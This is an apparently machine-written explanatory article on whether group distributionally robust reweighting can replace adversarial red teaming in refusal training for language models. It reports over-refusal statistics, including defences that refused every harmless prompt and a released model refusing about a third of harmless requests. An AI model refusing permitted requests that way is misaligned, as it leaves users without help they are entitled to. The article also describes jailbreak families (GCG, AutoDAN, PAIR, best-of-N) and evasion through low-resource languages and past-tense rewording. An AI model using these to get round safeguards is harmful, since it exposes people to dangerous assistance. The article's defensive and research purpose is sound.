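# Group distributionally robust training as a substitute for adversarial red teaming of language models

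## What problem are reweighting and red teaming each meant to solve?

A large language model can refuse nearly every harmful request in an ordinary test and still fail on particular kinds of prompt. Group distributionally robust training and adversarial red teaming are both meant to fix this weakness and make refusals more reliable. Group distributionally robust training reweights the data developers already have, so that the kinds of example the model handles worst count most. Red teaming means attacking the model on purpose to find failures, which developers can then use for training.

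### Refusals, jailbreaks and how researchers count them

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text on any subject. Developers then fine-tune the model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones, which is called refusal training. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to give harmful help despite this training.

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, defines a jailbreak formally. An attacker starts with a harmful request $P_{\text{harm}}$ that the model would normally refuse, applies a transformation $T$, and submits $P_j = T(P_{\text{harm}})$. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge decides that the reply fulfils the intent of $P_{\text{harm}}$. The judge sees the original request, not the transformed one, because the transformation may have made the wording unrecognisable. A black-box attacker can use only prompts and replies, while a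 white-box attacker can also use the model's parameters and gradients.

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Lower is safer. For $n$ requests with up to $K$ attempts each, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

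where $q_i$ is the request, $y_{it}$ is the reply on attempt $t$, and $J$ is the judge's verdict. One success in $K$ tries is enough for a request to count as broken.

Both subscripts strongly affect the ASR. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 90 attempts will succeed about 60% of the time. The judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into low-resource languages (languages with little training text) and put them to three open models. A judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases gave an ASR of 96.0%. A language-model judge that also scored how specific and convincing each reply was gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 replies from one of the three models, and 31 simply translated the request back into English. So an ASR is hard to interpret without its judge and attempt count, and comparing ASRs across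 papers is risky.

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 defences on two models, and two of the defences reached 0% ASR on plain harmful prompts by refusing all 250 harmless prompts as well. Released models can show a milder version of this trade-off. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) measured a mean ASR of 0.4% for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B over 60 languages, but the model also refused 32% of harmless requests built on the same sentence patterns. The true over-refusal rate may be somewhat lower, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

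### The attacks and benchmarks that recur

A handful of attacks appear again and again in this literature:

- Direct request: the harmful request as it stands, with no disguise. It serves as a baseline.
- Human-written jailbreak: a prompt that people devised by hand and reuse across many requests.
- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient): a search that uses the model's gradients to choose a string of tokens, the suffix, to append to the request.
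- AutoDAN: a genetic algorithm that mutates and recombines whole, readable prompts.
- PAIR: a second language model that rewrites the prompt in the light of the target's replies.
- Best-of-N resampling: many randomly altered copies of one prompt, where a single success suffices.

GCG and AutoDAN need white-box access, but PAIR and best-of-N only require sending prompts and reading replies, so any user could run them.

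Three benchmarks also recur. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) consists of 510 harmful behaviours and a standard procedure for scoring attacks. Its judge counts an attack as successful if the model clearly attempts the behaviour, even if the result would not work, which keeps the model's safety separate from its competence. The first round of tests ran 18 attack methods against 33 models. Every attack had a low attack success rate (ASR) on at least one model, and every model did poorly against at least one attack. *JailbreakBench* (2024) is an open benchmark that archives jailbreak prompts so that others can reproduce results, and it accepts attacks tailored to a particular defence. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, and researchers use it mostly to measure over-refusal.

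### What a low average can hide

Suppose a model has an attack success rate (ASR) of 2% on one of these benchmarks. It could fail about 2% of the time on every kind of prompt, or it could almost never fail on most prompts but fail often on a small subset. In the second case, an attacker who finds that subset can keep using prompts from it.

Language gives the clearest case of a low average concealing high failure rates in some groups. Neuwinger and colleagues translated 200 HarmBench requests into 60 languages and tested models including the small open model Apertus-v1.5-8B. Apertus gave no harmful answers to the original English requests, and its mean rate of harmful answers over the languages was only 1.9%. But the rate was 0.1% in German and in Chinese, 11.1% in Hausa and 15.5% in Yoruba. Because the 60 languages are weighted equally, Yoruba adds only about a quarter of a percentage point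 to the mean. Even a language in which the model answered every harmful request would add less than 1.7 points.

The same model refused 33.0% of harmless requests in English and 3.1% in Yoruba. It refuses less of everything in Yoruba, which suggests that refusal training barely reached that language. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks in 18 languages, analysed models' internal representations and found that harmful content in low-resource languages barely overlaps with the directions that produce refusals, so the refusal mechanism stays "intact but untriggered".

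Subject matter can hide failures in the same way. Naphade (2026), in *AIR-BENCH Live*, scored models on hundreds of risks drawn from regulation, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for full compliance. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.89 overall and a perfect 1.00 in many categories, but 0.21 on automated decision-making. Some of that gap may reflect a difference of policy, since a developer might not want refusals everywhere that a regulator sees a risk. The average would conceal it either way. (Two larger models in the test scored 1.00 throughout, but only because a moderation filter blocked every prompt before it reached them.)

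Language and subject also interact. Across the six models in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), the refusal rate for requests about political manipulation was 0.40 in English, 0.32 in Nigerian Pidgin and 0.12 in Yoruba. A developer who checked refusal rates only by language or only by subject could miss a combination that models rarely refuse. According to the study, however, the models' low refusal rate for hate speech in Yoruba probably reflects poor comprehension, and a model that misunderstands a request often gives no answer that would help someone do harm.

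Failure rates also depend on the style of the prompt. Mia and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 2.51% of XSTest's plainly worded harmful prompts, while nine attacks had an average success rate of 34% against it. Those two figures come from different sets of requests, so the attacks may not account for the whole gap. The nine attacks all used the same 50 requests, so they can be compared directly. GCG succeeded on 0% and AutoDAN on 76%, both far from the average. Even simple rewording can make a model fail. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that models which resist elaborate optimised attacks may still answer the same request when it is put in the past tense.

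### Three objectives

Ordinary training has the same problem, because it also minimises an average. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $x$ a prompt, and $y$ the desired answer (a refusal, if the prompt is harmful). The loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ grows as the model gives less probability to the desired answer. The training data is $\hat{P}$, and $L_g(\theta)$ is the mean loss over the part of it that belongs to group $g$. The alternatives to ordinary training differ in where they put a maximum.

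| Objective | In symbols | What "worst case" means |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training: minimise the mean loss over the data | $\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat{P}}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right]$ | There is none; every example counts equally |
| Group DRO: minimise the largest mean loss over groups | $\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$ | The predefined group with the highest mean loss |
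| Adversarial training: minimise the mean of the largest loss an attacker can cause | $\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat{P}}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)\right]$ | For each prompt, the most damaging change $\delta$ in the allowed set $\Delta$ |

These objectives can differ widely. In an invented example, 90 English prompts have a loss of 0.1 each and 10 Yoruba prompts have a loss of 1.0 each, so the mean loss is 0.19 and the worst group's loss is 1.0. An attacker then alters each prompt within the allowed set, which raises the loss to 2.0 on every English prompt and 2.5 on every Yoruba prompt. The adversarial objective, which is the mean loss after these changes, is 2.05. Training that lowered the Yoruba loss on unaltered prompts to 0.1 would solve the group problem, but it might not reduce the loss of 2.0 on the altered English prompts.

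Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) comes from work on classifiers. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained an image model to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background usually matched the bird. A model trained to minimise average loss reached 97.3% accuracy on test images overall but 60.0% on the worst group. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training images. The model classified nearly every training image in every group correctly, but it generalised much less well to new images from some groups than from others.

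"Distributional" refers to the proportions in which the known groups appear. Sagawa and colleagues want the model to withstand any change in those proportions, including a population in which half the photographs, or all of them, show waterbirds on land. The loss on any mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the loss on the worst group. Reducing the worst group's loss therefore protects against every mixture. The method assumes that the content of each group stays fixed. In refusal training, it covers the case where every harmful request arrives in Yoruba, provided that those requests resemble the Yoruba requests in the training set.

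Adversarial training keeps the proportions fixed and lets the prompts change. The allowed set $\Delta$ might be all suffixes up to a certain length, or all small shifts of a prompt's numerical embeddings. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a language model, so the training procedure searches for a $\delta$ that produces a high loss. A weak search will understate the loss a better attacker could cause.

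Adversarial training also keeps the outer average, so a language that makes up 1% of the data gets 1% of the weight, however hard the attacker works on each of its prompts. Hu and colleagues attribute the past-tense and translation failures to a related gap. They argue that adversarial training handles the worst change near each training prompt, but that the training prompts cover too little of ordinary language. So neither robust objective contains the other, and minimising either one does not guarantee a low ASR, because ASR depends on the replies the model generates.

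In recent writing on language models, GRPO usually means Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method unrelated to group DRO despite the similar name. Each of its "groups" is a set of answers sampled for the same prompt.

### The two jobs of red teaming

Asking whether reweighting can replace red teaming is ambiguous, because red teaming does two jobs.

One purpose of red teaming is to discover failures and measure how common they are. Mazeika and colleagues describe it as the way companies find vulnerabilities in their defences before release, and they built HarmBench because separate teams were measuring success in ways that couldn't be compared. Red teaming for this purpose produces information about the model, either a list of successful attack prompts or an attack success rate (ASR).

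The other purpose of red teaming is to supply training data, and Mazeika and colleagues use it this way too. They keep a pool of attack prompts, use GCG to keep improving them against the current model, and train the model to refuse the improved prompts, rather than fine-tuning it on a fixed set of harmful prompts. Here the attack prompts are only a means of producing a different model.

Reweighting is an alternative to red teaming as a source of training data. Both start with a model that still has weak spots after training on average loss, and both change what the next training step concentrates on. Reweighting is attractive because it needs no attacker, and optimised attacks take a lot of computation. Mazeika and colleagues put the computing time for a single GCG prompt at 20 minutes on an A100 graphics processor, for a model with 7 billion parameters. If a better weighting of existing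 data produced the same robustness, developers could skip the search for attacks.

Reweighting is much less useful for discovery and measurement. It produces no new prompts, and a low worst-group loss covers only groups that somebody has already defined. For example, somebody had to try past-tense prompts before anyone could make a group of them. The question of substitution therefore mainly concerns training data. It is whether a developer with a fixed set of harmful and harmless examples can, by reweighting them, get the protection that newly discovered attacks would have given.

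## How does reweighting make a model work on its worst cases?

Group DRO repeatedly adjusts the weight of each group during training. When a group's loss is high, its weight goes up, and the next training step does more to reduce that loss.

### The group DRO algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues start by rewriting the largest group loss as a maximum over weights. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the mean loss of group $g$, and let $q_1, \dots, q_m$ be non-negative weights that add up to 1. Then

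$$\max_{g} L_g(\theta) = \max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

where the maximum puts all the weight on the worst group. An earlier algorithm did this literally and trained on the group with the worst average loss at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their version moves the weights gradually:

1. Start with equal weights, $q_g = 1/m$.
2. Measure the mean loss $\ell_g$ of each group on some training examples.
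3. Multiply each weight by $\exp(\eta\,\ell_g)$, then divide all the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1 again. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the weights move.
4. Update the model to reduce the weighted loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla_\theta \ell_g$.
5. Go back to step 2.

Suppose a developer sorts the jailbreak prompts in a training set into four attack families, and the model's mean losses on them are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0. With equal weights, the weighted loss is 0.725. With $\eta = 1$, step 3 multiplies the weights by about 1.22, 1.35, 1.49 and 7.39, and after the division they are about 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.65. The weighted loss rises to about 1.40 because the weights have changed, while the model is still the same. The fourth family now contributes 1.29 of the 1.40, so the next update will mostly reduce its loss. If the losses stayed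 the same for another round, the fourth family's weight would reach 0.91.

Each round multiplies the previous weights, so past losses continue to affect them. Suppose that after the first round the model learns the fourth family so well that its loss drops to 0.2, while the other three losses rise to 0.5. The fourth family is now the easiest, but the next round only lowers its weight from 0.65 to 0.57. A small $\eta$ makes the weights steadier but slower to respond. *Not Safe for All* (2026), which used the algorithm on a safety task with 12 groups, set $\eta$ to 0.01. With that setting, the four-family example would need 100 rounds of unchanged losses to reach the weights that $\eta = 1$ gives in one round.

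Sagawa and colleagues found that the running time of reweighting differed from that of ordinary training by less than 5%. They also proved that the algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima). The proof does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex.

### A model that fits everything has no worst group

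Sagawa and colleagues also tested group DRO on two datasets larger than the waterbird photographs. The CelebA task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training faces are blond men. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually appear in contradictions in this dataset, so a classifier that relies on them fails on the exceptions.

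The table gives the accuracy on test examples from the worst group.

| Setting | Dataset | Average-loss training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |
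| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Under standard settings, group DRO did not help on CelebA and barely helped on MultiNLI. As on Waterbirds, the models from both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. Group DRO computes its weights only from training examples, so once a model fits all of them, there is no worst group left to upweight. If the four attack families had losses of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, one round with $\eta = 1$ would give the fourth a weight of 0.252 instead of 0.25.

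Regularisation, anything that stops a model from fitting its training data perfectly, brings the differences back. Sagawa and colleagues either stopped training early or raised the penalty on large parameters from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. A restricted model can't fit every group, so the training objective determines which groups it fits poorly. Under the strong penalty, the average-loss model got 97.6% of the Waterbirds training images right but only 35.7% of those in the worst group, while the group DRO model got 97.5% right in its worst group.

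Some gaps in the table overstate the benefit of group DRO, because the same regularisation made the average-loss model worse. When the researchers tuned each method separately, switching from average-loss training to group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA, and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

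Small groups need a further correction, since a model can fit 56 examples without learning much that carries over to new ones. Even under the strong penalty, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest Waterbirds group and by 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant the developer tunes. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 and 0.03 to that of a group of 3,500. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. With $C = 4$, the adjustment was too large and the model did worse on the large groups.

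### Weighting without group labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and labels cost money. Several methods avoid these labels by weighting individual examples according to their losses.

CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. For $n$ examples with losses $\ell_i$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell_i \quad \text{where } \sum_i q_i = 1 \text{ and } 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}$$

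The cap stops any example from counting for more than $1/\alpha$ times its ordinary share, so the weighted loss is largest when the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples share all the weight equally. If the four families are equally common and every prompt in a family has the same loss, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ is the mean of the two highest family losses, 0.4 and 2.0, which is 1.2.

CVaR limits the mean loss even on groups nobody has named. Any group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data has a mean loss no higher than $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$, because $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ is a maximum that already includes that group. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) use this to test models by finding the smallest $\alpha$ at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable. The test also catches poor performance on combinations of attributes,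 such as a particular age and race. They are more doubtful about using CVaR to train networks that can overfit.

KL-DRO also reweights single examples, but smoothly. It considers every reweighting $Q$ of the data $\hat{P}$ whose Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\hat{P}) = \sum_i q_i \log(q_i/p_i)$, is at most a chosen radius $\varepsilon$. The divergence is zero when $Q$ leaves the original weights $p_i$ alone, and it grows as $Q$ concentrates on fewer examples. The worst case over this set looks hard to compute, but it equals a minimum over one number, the temperature $\lambda$:

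$$\max_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\hat{P})\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell] \;=\; \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\left\{\lambda\varepsilon + \lambda\log \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}\left[e^{\ell/\lambda}\right]\right\}$$

To see where the right-hand side comes from, charge a price $\lambda$ for each unit of divergence. For a fixed price, the best $Q$ maximises $\sum_i q_i\ell_i - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\hat{P})$. Setting the derivative with respect to each $q_i$ to zero gives

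$$q_i \propto p_i\, e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$$

and putting those weights back into the expression leaves $\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$, the log-sum-exp term. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (2020) derives the same weights for sampling hard training examples more often, and *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) proves the formula for spans of text in language-model training. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, who apply KL-DRO to adversarial prompts, add a small constant to the temperature to keep the computation stable.

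A high temperature keeps the weights close to the original ones, and a low temperature concentrates them on the highest loss. At temperature 1, the weights in the four-family example equal those produced by one round of group DRO starting from equal weights with $\eta = 1$. This temperature corresponds to a radius $\varepsilon$ of about 0.35.

| Method | Loss 0.2 | Loss 0.3 | Loss 0.4 | Loss 2.0 | Weighted loss |
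|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.725 |
| KL-DRO, temperature 5 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| KL-DRO, temperature 1 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 1.40 |
| KL-DRO, temperature 0.25 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | over 0.99 | 1.99 |
| CVaR, worst half | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| CVaR, worst quarter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The two methods assign different weights after the first round because KL-DRO computes its weights from the current losses alone. In the case above, where the fourth family's loss fell to 0.2 and the others rose to 0.5, KL-DRO at temperature 1 would immediately cut the fourth family's weight to 0.20, while group DRO leaves it at 0.57.

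That quick response can be a weakness. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, followed CVaR training on Waterbirds and saw the set of upweighted examples change constantly. Waterbirds on land made up anywhere from 1% to 10% of it, and at times CVaR upweighted as few as 20% of them. Their own method chooses the examples once:

1. Train a model on average loss for a limited number of steps, and list the training examples that it misclassifies.
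2. Train a new model on the same data, with each listed example repeated a set number of times.

A briefly trained model tends to learn the easy shortcut first (water behind the bird means waterbird), so its mistakes are mostly the examples where the shortcut fails. On Waterbirds, the list contained 87.5% of the worst group, which made up 19.1% of the list but 1.2% of the training data. The choice of individual examples hardly mattered, since worst-group accuracy fell by 0.7 points when Liu and colleagues swapped each one for a random example from the same group. Refreshing the list more often had a much larger effect. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when the list was refreshed every 50 epochs (passes through the data) and 77.1% when it was refreshed every 10.

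Across four datasets, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over average-loss training. This closed 75% of the gap between average-loss training and group DRO, while CVaR closed much less of it.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments (toxic comments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
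| CVaR | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

All of these methods still needed some group labels, because Liu and colleagues tuned them on a validation set (data held back for choosing settings) with labelled groups. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The labelled set can be small, though, and 119 examples were enough for Waterbirds. For refusal training, this would mean labelling a few hundred prompts by attack family instead of the whole training set, but somebody would still have to know the families.

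### Do the weights matter if training goes on long enough?

In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) argue that the need for regularisation comes from a basic limit of reweighting. Their analysis covers every method that trains on a weighted average of example losses, including those that change the weights during training, such as group DRO, CVaR and KL-DRO. They prove that when a model has more parameters than training examples, all these methods produce a model close to the one that average-loss training would have produced.

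The proof is easiest to follow for a linear model with squared loss. Each training step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and the weights affect only the proportions. The parameters therefore always equal their starting values plus some combination of the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one set of parameters of this form fits every example perfectly. Any weighting that drives the training error to zero must converge to those parameters, so the choice of weights doesn't change the final model. Zhai and colleagues checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, where average-loss training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They extend the squared-loss result to very wide neural networks.

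Classification losses never quite reach zero, but something similar happens: the decision boundary of a linear classifier settles as far as possible from the nearest examples, and weights can't move it. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains why. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies of a point do not change its distance from the boundary.

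Mild regularisation doesn't help much either. Zhai and colleagues show that, for squared loss, if the regularised model's training loss still falls below $\epsilon$, its outputs differ from those of the model trained on average loss by at most about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. This agrees with the results of Sagawa and colleagues, who saw gains mostly once the model stopped fitting its training data.

Wang and colleagues blame the loss function rather than the number of parameters. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, shrinks exponentially as the model becomes more confident, so any fixed weight eventually has little effect. They replace it with a loss that shrinks only as a power of the confidence, so the weights keep affecting the boundary. In a theoretical setting with one rare class, the new loss brings the test error towards zero as the data grow, while the ordinary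 boundary gets at least one case in eight wrong. In experiments on image classifiers, it beat reweighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. The experiments didn't test whether such a loss would suit a language model.

The other reply is to stop training early, since the theorem describes training that goes on forever. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) starts from the observation that weights can help early in training even if their effect later fades. Zhai and colleagues accept this for easy tasks but point to larger comparisons in which reweighting brought no significant gain even with early stopping. More recent evidence is more favorable to group DRO. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that it generally corrected models better than retraining only their last layer, though it took longer.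 On one artificial dataset, it raised accuracy on the minority groups from almost zero to about 50% but reduced accuracy somewhat on the majority groups.

Refusal training fits the theorem's assumptions only partly. Developers usually fine-tune a language model for only a few epochs, so they stop early by default. But refusals are short and similar to one another, so a large model may fit all the refusals in its training set within those few epochs. Developers can easily check whether reweighting could help by comparing the groups' training losses at the point where training would normally stop. If the losses are all close to zero, changing the weights will have little effect.

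### Would simple balancing do as well?

Simply making all the groups count equally takes less compute. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared two ways of doing this with the more elaborate methods. One samples from every group equally often. The other cuts every group down to the size of the smallest, which for Waterbirds means keeping 224 of 4,795 images. They ran each method with 50 random combinations of settings on each of the same four datasets and averaged the worst-group accuracies.

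| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Drop without group labels in validation | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 73.5% | 15.6 points | 39 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 19.7 points | 74 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 78.4% | 17.2 points | 33 |
| Cutting groups to equal size | 78.8% | 10.4 points | 5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 14.9 points | 39 |

Group DRO still came first, but it beat discarding data by only 1.7 points. The baseline, average-loss training, was also much stronger here than in the earlier work. It reached 85.5% on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 63.7% in the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues and 72.6% in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Much of the apparent gain from reweighting could therefore come from careful tuning with group labels, and Just Train Twice has almost no advantage left.

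The exception is MultiNLI, where group DRO reached 78.0% and the next best method 69.6%. Sagawa and colleagues had also found that equal sampling came within about six points of group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA, but did worse than average-loss training on MultiNLI, at 64.8% against 66.4%. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) also found that weighting the MultiNLI groups equally hurts, and attributed this to the extra weight on noisy examples from small groups.

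These results make sense if balancing corrects for rarity and group DRO corrects for difficulty. If the four attack families are equally common, balancing leaves every weight at 0.25, and the family with a loss of 2.0 gets no extra weight. If that family is hard only because the training set has few examples of it, balancing should recover most of group DRO's benefit without tracking losses. Yoruba prompts may be such a case, if refusal training included very few of them. An attack family that is common in the data but still succeeds would need something like group DRO.

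### When a high loss is misleading

All the loss-based methods treat high-loss examples as ones the model should learn, but some examples have a high loss because the data is wrong. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested this on COMPAS, a small dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. CVaR and a related method were unstable and did worse than average-loss training. Removing the 1,000 highest-loss examples from the 5,049 in the training set made both methods stable and accurate. Flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data made both much worse again but barely hurt average-loss training.

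The remedy is to drop a small fraction of each batch, the examples with the highest losses, before computing the worst case. This raised CVaR's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2% on CelebA and from 63.9% to 68.0% on CivilComments. The fraction has to be small, and the best value on CelebA was 0.5%. But a rare attack that works also produces very high losses, and a filter based only on loss can't separate it from a labelling error.

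Work from 2025 has not removed this ambiguity. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) turns the maximum over reweightings into a minimum, so that examples with high losses count less. Applied to the four attack families with KL divergence and temperature 1, this would give the fourth family a weight of 0.06 instead of 0.65. Which weight is right depends on whether that family's labels are correct, which can't be determined from the losses. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) derives error guarantees for robust training on data with outliers. In refusal training, the dangerous mistake would be labelling a harmless request as one to refuse. A well-behaved model has a high loss on that example, so upweighting it teaches over-refusal. Group DRO is less exposed to such mistakes than CVaR, since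 a few bad labels change a large group's mean only slightly.

Group DRO can also upweight the wrong group when the labels are correct, if some groups have higher losses by nature. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) trained speech recognisers with languages as groups. Spanish had many long recordings, which raise the loss, so group DRO gave it extra weight even though it was among the languages the model handled best. A group like this keeps the highest loss however well the model does, and its weight grows until the other groups have almost none. *CTC-DRO* compares batches of similar length and divides each group's loss by its current weight plus a constant, which slows the growth of weights that are already large. This cut the error rate for the worst language by up to 47.1%.

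Refusal training could have the same problem. A harmless request has many good answers, so even an excellent model gives a fairly low probability to the one in the training data, while refusals are easy to predict. If harmless requests formed one group and each attack family formed its own, group DRO might keep moving weight towards harmless requests and away from attacks. A developer could avoid this by comparing losses only among the attack families.

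Lower group losses may not improve what the developer cares about. In *STaR-DRO*'s (2026) experiments on assigning codes to text, standard group DRO reduced the average group loss compared with ordinary fine-tuning but lowered two measures of correct coding by 2.11 and 1.35 points. *STaR-DRO* proposes a more stable weighting that improved both by 1.13 points. For refusals, the equivalent failure would be a lower worst-group loss with no fall in attack success rate.

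### Groups that change during training

In all these experiments the groups were fixed before training began. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, instead let the model's current performance define them. They train language models on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, where the model samples several answers to each problem and learns from the ones that turn out to be correct. Their method adds four steps:

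1. For each problem, record whether at least one of eight sampled answers is correct, and average this over recent attempts.
2. Sort the problems into bins by that average, for example 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. A problem changes bins only when its average passes the boundary by a set margin, so that chance results don't move it back and forth.
3. Keep a running average of the mean loss in each bin. Using the mean stops a bin from gaining weight just because it contains many problems.
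4. Give bins with high losses more weight in the next update, much as group DRO does.

As the model improves, problems move to easier bins and the weight shifts to those that are still hard. Panaganti and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using about 14,000 problems. They measured pass@8, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight tries. Compared with the same reinforcement learning without reweighting, pass@8 rose by 9.74%, 13.13% and 8.96% for the three sizes. These gains are relative, so a 13.13% gain would raise a score of 50% to about 56.6%. In a separate experiment, they did not reweight the problems but sampled more answers to the hard ones within the same total budget, which gave similar gains of 9.20% to 10.64%.

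Panaganti and colleagues tested mathematical reasoning, not safety, so they report no refusal rates or attack success rates. The method would carry over fairly naturally, because an attack success rate over eight attempts also counts a prompt as successful if any attempt works. A developer could sort training prompts by how often they currently get a harmful answer and upweight those that still get one, without labelling any attack families. Scoring would be less reliable, because a program can check a mathematical answer against the known solution, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes a judge. A judge that wrongly marked harmless replies as harmful would send the extra weight to the wrong prompts.

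## How does training with an attacker in the loop work?

Attacker-in-the-loop training searches for a version of a harmful request that the current model would answer, then trains the model to refuse that version. Reweighting, by contrast, doesn't change the prompts.

### The loop

Each round has four steps:

1. Take a harmful request from the training set, along with a harmful answer and a refusal.
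2. Search for a change to the request that makes the current model more likely to give the harmful answer.
3. Update the model so that, with the change in place, the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
4. In the same update, train on harmless conversations, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

The next round searches again, because the update may have stopped the old change from working.

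Suppose a model gives the refusal a probability of 0.99 on a plain harmful request. The loss is $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01, so even a large weight on this example would hardly change the model. If the search finds a suffix that cuts the probability to 0.2, the loss rises to 1.61, which is large enough to change the model. The search can therefore keep producing useful training examples after the model has fitted its original data and reweighting has stopped working.

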